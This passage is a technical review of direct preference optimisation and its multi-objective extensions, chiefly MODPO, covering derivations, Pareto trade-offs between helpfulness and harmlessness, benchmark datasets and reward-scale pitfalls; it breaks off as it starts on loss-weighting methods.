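# Multi-objective alignment of language models through direct preference optimisation: methods, reproducibility and fair comparison

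## Background: preference training with one objective and with several

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on human judgements. It uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one labelled, and treats training as ordinary classification. The model learns to make the probability of the better answer, relative to its value before training, higher than that of the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method at the time, which needs a separate reward model and much more computation.

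Developers usually want more than one thing from a model. An assistant should help its users but refuse to help them hurt anyone, and a summary should be short but faithful to its source. Each quality that people judge answers on is called an objective, and objectives often conflict. Since 2023, researchers have published a series of methods that extend DPO to several objectives. An obvious alternative that needs little compute, DPO loss weighting, minimises a weighted sum of ordinary DPO losses, one per objective. Researchers still dispute how much the more elaborate methods improve on it, and the dispute is hard to follow without the single-objective mathematics that all these methods share.

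### Pairs, rewards and the KL penalty

Write $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for an answer. A preference pair consists of a prompt, the answer $y_w$ that an annotator preferred, and the answer $y_l$ that lost. To learn from such pairs one needs an assumption about how the labels come about, and nearly everyone in this literature uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, a single number, and the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

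$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of one unit gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the difference counts: adding 100 to both rewards changes nothing. That looks like a technicality, but the whole DPO derivation turns on it.

RLHF first estimates the hidden reward. The reward model $r_\phi$ (with parameters $\phi$) is typically a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, and training makes the observed labels as likely as possible by minimising

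$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model $\pi_\theta$, which assigns each answer a probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, to pursue

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

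Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The KL divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the trained model's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model's answers varied, and it keeps them close to the kind of answer the reward model was trained on. Practice varies a lot, though. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set the coefficient at 0.001 and suspected they could have dropped the penalty altogether.

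### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues showed that the two stages of RLHF can be combined into one. Their derivation has four steps, and recent accounts such as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) repeat it unchanged.

Start by solving the KL-penalised problem on paper, for any reward $r$. Written out, the aim is to maximise the average of $r(x,y) - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is the same as minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - r(x,y)/\beta$. The reward term can move inside the logarithm, where it becomes a factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ multiplying $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. That product does not sum to one over all answers, so divide it by its sum,

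$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

known as the partition function. What remains to minimise is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and this rescaled distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$, on which $\pi$ has no influence. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide. The optimal model is therefore

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

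The optimal model under a KL penalty of weight β is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. A one-unit advantage in reward multiplies an answer's odds over another by about 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

The formula is useless as it stands, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. But it can run backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through the optimal model, as a log-ratio plus a term that depends on the prompt alone:

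$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry model. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l\mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

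Every quantity on the right is a probability that a language model can compute. The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the trainable model $\pi_\theta$. Write $s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the resulting log-ratio, which is the model's implicit reward. Fitting it to the labels by maximum likelihood, exactly as RLHF fits its reward model, gives the DPO loss:

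$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Each training step raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with more weight on pairs where the implicit reward of $y_l$ is higher relative to that of $y_w$. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's text could degenerate. Unlike in RLHF, β cannot be zero in DPO, because the loss would then be the same constant for every model.

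The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF share an optimum, provided that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and $\pi$ can be any distribution. It does not cover finite networks trained on finite data, and in practice the two methods give different results. When Rafailov and colleagues tested both on summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, and the RLHF model's 57% of the time. The same caveat applies whenever a multi-objective method comes with a proof of equivalence.

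### What one label per pair leaves out

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) includes two answers to a prompt asking how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, gives a plan that involves choosing the items beforehand, distracting the staff and wearing nothing memorable. A model with safety training replies that stealing is illegal and can have serious consequences. An annotator who judges only how well the answer addresses the question should pick the plan, and one who judges only harm should pick the refusal.

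With a single label per pair, somebody has to settle the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness before training begins, and the data don't record that there was one. Suppose the plan's reward is two units higher than the refusal's on helpfulness and two units lower on harmlessness, and half the annotators judge by each objective. The labels then split evenly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an even split means equal rewards, the same result two interchangeable answers would give. DPO fitted to these labels therefore leaves the odds between the plan and the refusal unchanged from the reference model.

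Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on helpfulness labels did much worse than chance at predicting harmlessness labels, and vice versa. Training on both kinds of data worked better, particularly in larger models, so one reward model can learn both objectives when the prompt makes clear which one applies. But a single reward model still fixes one trade-off for all users, and that trade-off may be a bad one. Some of their early assistants, for example, recommended therapy to any user who expressed the slightest displeasure.

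There is some evidence that training on separate labels also produces better models. Ji and colleagues had annotators rank answers on helpfulness, on harmlessness, and on both combined. With GPT-4 as judge, the model trained on the separate rankings beat Alpaca-7B in 86% of comparisons on helpfulness and 83% on harmlessness, compared with 65% and 69% for the model trained on the combined ranking. The labels may not explain all of the difference, because the training algorithms also differed. Only the run with separate rankings adjusted the weight on harm during training.

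### Weights, dominance and the Pareto front

With $m$ objectives there are $m$ rewards, $r_1,\dots,r_m$, and "the best model" no longer has an obvious meaning. Two models are still easy to compare when one dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) states the same definition in terms of losses. A model that no other model dominates is Pareto optimal, and the Pareto front is the set of trade-offs that such models achieve. Moving along the front to improve on one objective means doing worse on at least one other.

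Choosing a point on the front requires a statement of priorities, and the usual one is a weight vector $w = (w_1,\dots,w_m)$, non-negative numbers that sum to one. Linear scalarisation uses it to turn several rewards into one:

$$r_w(x,y) = w_1 r_1(x,y) + \dots + w_m r_m(x,y).$$

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, show what the weights do to a model's behaviour. Their prompt was a question about which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed deer, ducks, elk and bear and praised the outdoors. With equal weights it gave a similar list and added advice on licences and local law. With all the weight on harmlessness it declined to answer. (The numbers in $w$ mean little without the scales of the rewards: if one reward ranges over ten units and the other over one, equal weights are far from equal priorities.)

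If every weight is positive, a model that maximises the weighted sum is Pareto optimal, but a Pareto optimal model may not maximise the sum for any choice of weights. For example, suppose three models have helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (10, 0) for A, (4, 4) for B and (0, 10) for C. None dominates another, so all three are on the front. With equal weights that sum to 1, A and C each have a weighted sum of 5, while B has 4. With any other weights, either A or C scores above 5 and B still scores 4, so no weighted sum selects B. B lies in a dent in the front, which makes the front non-convex. If B were at (6, 6), the front would bulge outwards instead, and B would have the highest weighted sum for every weight on helpfulness between 0.4 and 0.6. Points that maximise some weighted sum are called supported points.

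This may matter less for language models than the drawing suggests. A system that sends each prompt to A or C at random, with equal probability, averages (5, 5), which beats B on both objectives. This mixture is itself a distribution over answers, so if a model could represent any distribution, there would be no dents in the average rewards. Dents reappear when a network cannot represent the mixture or training fails to find it. They also matter to anyone who cares about more than averages, since a system that gives harmful answers to half its prompts is a poor one whatever its average reward.

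*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists the assumption that human preferences add up linearly among the limitations of its method. Weighted sums remain the common choice, but some later work drops this assumption. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) treats conflicting objectives as having "no natural scalarization", and maximises one objective subject to minimum levels on the others. *MINT* (2026) selects training pairs by whichever objective scores lowest. Applied to the three models on the chart, the lowest-score rule and a minimum of 3 on harmlessness would both pick B.

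### Reinforcement learning on a weighted sum

Multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback (MORLHF) applies linear scalarisation directly. It fits one reward model per objective, fixes a weight vector, and runs the usual reinforcement learning on the weighted sum of their rewards, with the same penalty of β times the KL divergence. Each run produces one language model for one weight vector, so every additional trade-off requires another run and another stored copy of the model.

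Lee and colleagues traced a two-objective front at eleven weight vectors, in steps of 0.1, using a model with seven billion parameters. MORLHF took 101.94 GPU hours, or a little over nine per run. A single model that takes the weights in its prompt took 8.95 GPU hours for the whole front, so practically all of the saving came from doing fewer runs. The compute needed for separate runs grows quickly with the number of objectives, since the same grid has 66 weight vectors with three objectives and 286 with four.

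Methods built on DPO reduce this computation in different ways. Multi-objective DPO (MODPO) trains on one objective's preference pairs, with the DPO loss shifted by a margin from reward models of the other objectives. Zhou and colleagues report that it takes 4.0 GPU hours per model on a safety task, against 13.8 for MORLHF. Like DPO loss weighting, MODPO still trains one model per weight vector. To avoid these repeated runs, a method must either train a model that accepts the weights as an input or merge a few trained models to produce models for the weights in between.

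### The recurring datasets

Four datasets carry most of the experiments, and they differ in whether a single pair can show a conflict at all.

- BeaverTails holds 361,903 pairs of answers to provocative prompts, with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness; according to Ji and colleagues, annotators agreed with one another on only about 62% and 61% of them respectively.
- HH-RLHF, from Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, has roughly 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness, drawn from different conversations, so that each pair has a label for one objective and none for the other.
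- UltraFeedback, by Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, contains about 64,000 instructions with four answers each, which GPT-4 scored on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. A popular binarised version, which *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses, sets the answer with the best overall score against a random other one and so throws the separate scores away.
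- Reddit TL;DR consists of forum posts and their summaries, for which Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 human comparisons with one overall judgement each; multi-objective studies have to supply further objectives, such as faithfulness, from reward models of their own.

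## Theory of the loss with a reward margin (MODPO)

DPO fits whatever reward produced its labels, so it could train a model on a weighted sum of rewards if annotators judged every pair by that sum. But each new weight vector would need new labels, and few people could say which of two answers is better when harmlessness counts for 70% and helpfulness for 30%. MODPO, which Zhou and colleagues posted in 2023 and published at the ACL conference in 2024, takes its labels from a single objective and adds the others as numerical rewards.

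### From the weighted reward to the loss

Let $\mathcal{D}_k$ be a dataset of human comparisons between answers on objective $k$. Let $w_k$ and $r_k$ be the weight and reward for this objective, and let $w_{-k}$ and $r_{-k}$ be the vectors of weights and rewards for the others. The weighted sum of rewards is then $w_k r_k + w_{-k}^\top r_{-k}$. The target $\pi_w$ is the optimum of MORLHF for these weights.

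The log-ratio formula behind DPO holds for any reward, including a weighted sum:

$$w_k r_k(x,y) + w_{-k}^\top r_{-k}(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Nobody has labels for the left-hand side. The labels in $\mathcal{D}_k$ depend on $r_k$ alone, through the Bradley-Terry model, $p_k(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma(r_k(x,y_1)-r_k(x,y_2))$. So solve for $r_k$, by moving the other rewards to the right and dividing by $w_k$:

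$$r_k(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{w_k}\log\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \frac{\beta}{w_k}\log Z(x) - \frac{1}{w_k}w_{-k}^\top r_{-k}(x,y).$$

When this goes into the Bradley-Terry model, the term with $Z(x)$ cancels, as in DPO. It remains to replace the unknown $\pi_w$ with the trainable model $\pi_\theta$, and the true rewards $r_{-k}$ with estimates $\hat r_{-k}$. Maximum likelihood then gives the MODPO loss:

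$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MODPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_k}\!\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{w_k}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{w_k}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - \frac{1}{w_k}w_{-k}^\top\big(\hat r_{-k}(x,y_w)-\hat r_{-k}(x,y_l)\big)\right)\right].$$

The last term inside the logistic function is the margin. The factor $\beta/w_k$ appears because the model's log-ratio represents the whole weighted sum of rewards, while the preference labels reflect only $r_k$. When $w_k=1$, the margin vanishes and the loss reduces to the DPO loss.

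Training has two stages. The first fits a margin reward model for each objective other than $k$, or uses a published one. The second trains one language model per weight vector on $\mathcal{D}_k$ with the loss above. All weight vectors use the same margin reward models, and because the pairs stay fixed during training, each answer needs scoring only once. The other objectives don't need preference pairs of their own, since a word count or a classifier that flags false statements can supply a margin.

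### One pair in numbers

Suppose β is 0.1, the weights are (0.5, 0.5), and the model has a log-ratio gap of 3 on a pair, meaning that training has so far multiplied the odds of $y_w$ over $y_l$ by about 20. The other objective's reward also favours $y_w$, by 1. The DPO loss on this pair is $-\log\sigma(0.1\times 3)$, or about 0.554. MODPO doubles the coefficient on the log-ratio gap and subtracts a margin of 1, so its loss is $-\log\sigma(0.2\times 3-1)=-\log\sigma(-0.4)$, or about 0.913.

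A log-ratio gap of 3 amounts to 0.3 units of weighted reward, but the other objective alone should contribute 0.5. The gap therefore implies that $y_w$ is worse than $y_l$ by 0.4 on objective $k$. The annotator chose $y_w$, so the loss is high. Gradient descent widens the gap, and the slope of the loss with respect to the gap is about 2.8 times as large in magnitude as under DPO (0.120 against 0.043). If the other reward had favoured $y_l$ by 1 instead, the MODPO loss would be only 0.184 and the slope's magnitude 0.034.

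The margin also changes the log-ratio gap at which the loss is lowest. Suppose many annotators judge this pair on objective $k$ and 73% of them choose $y_w$, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. DPO's loss is then lowest at a log-ratio gap of 10. MODPO's loss is also lowest at 10 if $y_w$ scores 1 higher than $y_l$ on the other objective, but at 0 if it scores 1 lower, and at −5 if it scores 2 lower. In the last case, the trained model gives $y_w$ a lower probability relative to $y_l$ than the reference model does, although most annotators preferred $y_w$ on objective $k$. This is the right outcome if $y_w$ is a plan for shoplifting and $y_l$ is a refusal that is slightly less helpful but far less harmful.

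### What the proposition guarantees

Zhou and colleagues prove that subtracting a fixed function from the log-ratio doesn't limit the rewards that the model can represent. For any reference model, any β above zero, any function $g(x,y)$ and any reward $r$, there is a model $\pi$ such that $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-g$ equals $r$ up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

The proof is short. Add $g$ to $r$ and treat the sum as a reward in its own right. It has an optimal model, $\pi_{r+g}$, and the log-ratio formula gives

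$$r(x,y)+g(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{r+g}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Moving $g$ to the right and $\beta\log Z(x)$ to the left leaves $r$ minus a term that depends only on the prompt on the left-hand side. Rafailov and colleagues showed that such a term affects neither the Bradley-Terry probabilities nor the optimal model under a KL penalty. Replacing $\beta$ with $\beta/w_k$ and setting $g$ to the weighted rewards of the other objectives, divided by $w_k$, gives MODPO.

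Because $g$ can be anything, the result is weaker than it may look. The margin could come from a perfect reward model, a poor one or a random number generator, and some language model would still fit the labels of objective $k$ perfectly. The same algebra shows which one. Given unlimited data and an unrestricted model, MODPO converges to

$$\hat\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{w_k r_k(x,y)+w_{-k}^\top\hat r_{-k}(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

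which is the desired $\pi_w$ only if the estimated rewards are right. It also follows that the lowest achievable training loss is the same for every margin, so a low loss is no evidence that the margin is any good. Zhou and colleagues point to the similar training accuracies of MODPO and DPO as a sign that MODPO trains stably. That is a fair reading, but a useless margin could produce similar accuracies too.

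### Conditions for the same optimum as MORLHF

With true rewards, $\pi_w$ is by construction the optimum of both MODPO and MORLHF. Otherwise, the claim that they share an optimum holds only if the margin rewards are accurate and on a common scale, the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, there is enough data to estimate choice probabilities, and the language model can represent any distribution over answers.

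Reward model accuracy matters a great deal because β is small. At β = 0.1 and equal weights, an error of one unit in the other objective's reward gap shifts the log-odds between two answers by 5, which changes the odds by a factor of about 150. Errors in MORLHF's reward models affect its optimum in the same way. MORLHF scores answers that the language model writes during training, which may drift away from the reward models' training data. MODPO scores only the answers in $\mathcal{D}_k$, but these can also differ from that data. In HH-RLHF, for example, where no pair has both labels, a harmlessness model trained on one part has to score answers from the other.

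The form of the margin reward model may add to this problem. In their safety experiments, Zhou and colleagues use an implicit reward, the log-ratio of a language model first trained with DPO on harmlessness. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work in which implicit rewards generalised significantly worse than explicit reward models when the data shifted. Zhou and colleagues tried both forms and found that neither was consistently better, but they compared them on a single dataset in which the same answers had both kinds of label.

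The scale of the rewards is easier to overlook. A reward model fitted to preference pairs has natural units, since the Bradley-Terry model ties each reward gap to a choice probability. Scores from rules or from a rating model have whatever units their designer chose. If someone multiplies the other objective's reward by ten and keeps the weights at (0.5, 0.5), MODPO finds the optimum for the original rewards with weights of about (0.09, 0.91) and a KL coefficient β of about 0.018 instead of 0.1. A sweep over the weights would still produce a curve, but most of its points would lie near one end, and each would have a different effective β.

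*AMoPO* (2025), which proposes a rival method without reward models, shows how this can arise in a comparison. Its MODPO baseline takes the margin from ArmoRM, a rating model trained on datasets such as HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback, with β = 0.2 and a weight of 0.5. The set-up does not put the ratings on the same scale as the pair labels. The paper also prints the MODPO loss with the margin inside the bracket that $\beta/w_k$ multiplies, which at these settings would shrink the margin to 40% of its proper size. The error may be only in the printed formula and not in the code, but either way the baseline's weight of 0.5 is hard to interpret.

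The Bradley-Terry assumption applies only to the labels of objective $k$, and to any margin reward model that learns from pairs. Its effect depends on the amount of data. Most datasets have one label per pair, and for a single label the MODPO loss keeps falling as the log-ratio gap grows, whatever the margin. A network that could memorise its training pairs would widen every gap without limit, until the margins no longer mattered. Yang and colleagues cite findings that DPO's implicit rewards tend towards infinite size, often leaving even the preferred answers with almost no probability. In practice, parameter sharing between similar pairs and early stopping prevent this, so the stopping point partly determines how much the margin matters.

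Yang and colleagues argue that DPO and RLHF share an optimum only under a further condition, that the reference model doesn't disfavour the preferred answer too strongly. With a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.1, the threshold is a reference model that gives the losing answer 22,000 times the probability of the winning one. Beyond it, the optimal RLHF model still gives the losing answer the higher probability, because the KL penalty outweighs the reward. Ratios this large are not unusual, since an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. This threshold is correct and applies to both MODPO and MORLHF. But their proof that DPO's optimum is different treats every label as certain, which makes DPO's optimal reward gap infinite. If 27% of annotators choose the losing answer, as the Bradley-Terry model implies for a gap of 1, DPO's loss is lowest at exactly the RLHF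 gap, and the extra condition is unnecessary.

Their experiments give more reason for concern than their theorem. They started from deliberately misaligned reference models, trained on clean data, and measured length-adjusted win rates on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2. DPO scored between 15% and 17%, while their variant, which adds a positive margin for the preferred answer, scored between 24% and 28%. With real, mostly one-sided labels, a bad reference model evidently hurts DPO.

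### When the model cannot represent the optimum

No real network can represent every distribution over answers, and Zhou and colleagues restrict theirs further by using LoRA, which freezes the original network and trains a small set of added weights. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyses how such limits affect DPO and RLHF when data are unlimited and optimisation is perfect. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the language model can't represent the optimal policy, RLHF finds the best policy the language model can represent, while DPO may not. If the language model can represent the optimal policy but the reward model can't represent the true reward, DPO does at least as well as RLHF.

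MODPO lies between the two. If the language model can represent only some policies and the rewards are correct, MORLHF cannot do worse than MODPO, because it searches directly for the best policy the model can represent. MODPO avoids the error from an inadequate reward model only for objective $k$, since it still depends on reward models for the other objectives.

Shi and colleagues also find that DPO can need more data than an explicit reward model. They construct a task in which the reward depends on only $s$ of $d$ features. After $n$ comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least of order $d/n$, while a reward model that exploits the sparsity reaches about $s\log d/n$. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, the numerators are 1,000 and roughly 70, ignoring constants. A MODPO user with plenty of labels for one objective and few for another might therefore do better to use the well-labelled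 objective as objective $k$ and fit an explicit reward model to the other.

What DPO converges to when the optimum is out of reach is the subject of Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. A misspecified estimator is one that searches a set of candidates that doesn't contain the truth. Let $\mathcal{R}_\beta$ be the set of implicit rewards that a given network can express. DPO picks

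$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}_\beta}\sum_{x,y,y'}n_{x,y,y'}\;d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{r^*}(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_r(y\succ y'\mid x)\big),$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward, $n_{x,y,y'}$ is the number of times each pair occurs in the data, and $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ compares the two probabilities of choosing $y$. If $\mathcal{R}_\beta$ contains the true reward (give or take a prompt-only term), the pair counts don't matter. Otherwise they determine which errors DPO tolerates, and more data of the same kind won't help.

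Their example has one prompt and three answers, with rewards 3, 2 and 1. The model has a single parameter θ and gives the best answer a probability proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, the middle one $e^{\theta}$ and the worst one 1. It starts at θ = 0, with equal probabilities and an average reward of 2. If nearly all the pairs compare the middle answer with the worst, the labels favour the middle answer, so DPO makes θ positive, which lowers the probability of the best answer. With only those pairs and β = 2, θ ends at 0.5. The best answer's probability falls from 33% to 19%, the middle one's rises to 51%, and the average reward drops to 1.88. RLHF with a correct reward model would make θ negative, as would DPO if most pairs compared the best answer with the middle one.

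Gopalan and colleagues base their general analysis on large values of β, where the trained model stays close to the reference model, but practitioners often use 0.1. The example doesn't require a large β, however. At β = 0.1, θ would end at 10, and the model would almost never give the best answer.

The same example applies to MODPO if 3, 2 and 1 are the weighted sums of two rewards and the margins are exact. MODPO then matches the log-ratio gap to the weighted reward gap on whichever pairs $\mathcal{D}_k$ contains, and θ ends at the same 0.5. So if the network is too limited to express the weighted reward, even perfect margin rewards and unlimited labels don't guarantee the MORLHF optimum, or even an improvement on the reference model. The theorem that MODPO and MORLHF have the same optimum is about unrestricted models.

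The choice of $k$ can therefore matter in practice. With two objectives, swapping which one supplies the pairs and which the margin makes no difference for an unrestricted model, but it can lead to a different model at the same weights if the model is restricted. Zhou and colleagues swapped helpfulness and harmlessness in this way and got similar fronts, which is mild evidence that the effect was small in their setting.

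The effect of misspecification may be larger in other settings. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a correction that gives each training answer a learnable offset inside the logistic function, in the same place as MODPO's margin. A penalty restricts the offsets to changes in reward that would leave the RLHF solution unchanged. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy was 25% before training, 27% after DPO and 39% after AuxDPO. Such offsets could also absorb noise in the labels, so correcting misspecification may not account for all of the gain.

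### Small weights and the endpoints

Both $\beta/w_k$ and the margin have $w_k$ in the denominator, so both grow without bound as the weight on objective $k$ approaches zero. For the pair from the numerical example, with β = 0.1, a log-ratio gap of 3 and a reward gap of 1 on the other objective, the loss behaves as follows.

| Weight $w_k$ | $\beta/w_k$ | Margin | Loss | Pull on the log-ratio gap |
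|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain DPO) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.554 | 0.043 |
| 0.9 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.588 | 0.049 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.913 | 0.120 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 9 | 6.00 | 0.998 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 99 | 69.0 | 10.0 |

As $w_k$ goes to zero, the ideal log-ratio gap for this pair stays finite and approaches 10, the other objective's reward gap divided by β. But the loss becomes very steep below the ideal gap and nearly flat above it. At $w_k=0.01$, the loss is about 9 when the log-ratio gap is 9 and practically zero when the gap is 11. Pairs that fall short of their margins therefore dominate the gradient, and with one label per pair, nothing stops the others from overshooting. Adam, the optimiser that Zhou and colleagues use, scales its steps by the recent size of the gradients, which compensates for their overall growth but not for the imbalance between pairs.

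The loss is undefined at $w_k=0$. In the safety experiments, where helpfulness supplies the pairs, this endpoint puts all the weight on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues already have a model for it, the DPO model whose log-ratio serves as the harmlessness reward. At $w_k=1$, the loss reduces to plain DPO on helpfulness. Both ends of the MODPO front are therefore ordinary DPO models, and DPO loss weighting has the same endpoints, so any real advantage of MODPO over this simpler method must appear at intermediate weights. The endpoints also have a weaker guarantee than the rest of the front. Lee and colleagues point out that a model with zero weight on an objective is only guaranteed to be weakly Pareto optimal, since it may be possible to improve the neglected objective without worsening the other.

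Zhou and colleagues describe another way round the division, which they developed for problems without any preference pairs. Take pairs of answers and assign the labels by coin flip. Random labels carry no information about the answers, so they amount to a dummy objective whose reward depends only on the prompt. Give the dummy a coefficient of 1 and put the entire weighted reward $r_w$ into the margin:

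$$-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{rand}}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)-\big(r_w(x,y_w)-r_w(x,y_l)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

Each answer in a pair is equally likely to be labelled the winner, so the average loss is lowest when the gap in implicit reward $s_\theta$ equals the gap in weighted reward. The procedure is in effect a regression on reward differences, and no objective's weight appears in a denominator. It needs a reward model for every objective, including $k$. The labels must also stay unpredictable, because a network trained on the same random label for a pair in every epoch can memorise it.

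With two labelled objectives, a simpler precaution is to take the pairs from the objective with the larger weight, which the symmetry of the derivation allows. Then $w_k$ is at least 0.5, and $\beta/w_k$ is at most $2\beta$. This requires a second margin reward model.

### Length as the other objective

DPO tends to make models long-winded. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that preferred answers in HH-RLHF are only slightly longer than rejected ones, at 80 tokens against 76 on average, yet a DPO model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data. Their remedy is to subtract α for every token from the reward, where α is a small constant. The DPO derivation then goes through as before and gives

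$$-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)+\alpha|y_w|-\alpha|y_l|\Big)\Big],$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in $y$.

This loss is MODPO with brevity as the other objective. The margin reward is $-|y|$, the weights are $w_k=1/(1+\alpha)$ on quality and $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ on brevity, and the KL coefficient is $\beta/(1+\alpha)$. Dividing that coefficient by $w_k$ gives β, and the ratio of the brevity weight to the quality weight is α. The margin is therefore $\alpha|y_l|-\alpha|y_w|$, and subtracting it gives exactly the loss above. Park and colleagues note the similarity, and Zhou, Liu and colleagues include a script for this case in their released code.

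The plus sign in front of $\alpha|y_w|$ weakens the training signal for long winners, though it can be misread as rewarding length. A long winner has a lower loss at any given log-ratio gap, so training does less to raise its probability than it does for a short winner. Park and colleagues compare this to a separate learning rate for each pair. The comparison fits a single gradient step, but the margin also changes the point at which training should end.

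With α = 0.01, which Park and colleagues used for one of their HH-RLHF runs, 100 extra tokens lower the reward by one unit. The margin is exact because length needs no reward model, although someone still has to choose the penalty per token. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the preferred ones in the data. At a fixed β, the penalty shortened the answers considerably and made no statistically significant difference to the win rate. Raising β also shortened answers, but it keeps the model nearer to the reference model in every respect. At the same average answer length, runs with a low β and a length penalty won more often than runs with a raised β, by close to 20% on HH-RLHF and 15% on Reddit TL;DR.

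## Theory of combining losses and gradients without reward models

MODPO needs a reward model, or some other numerical score, for every objective except one. When each objective has its own preference pairs, developers can do without reward models by computing one ordinary DPO loss per objective and combining the losses, or their gradients, into a single training step.

### Two simple recipes

DPO loss weighting, which Zhou and colleagues used as a baseline, trains on all the preference datasets at once and minimises

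$$\mathcal{L}_{w}(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_i).$$

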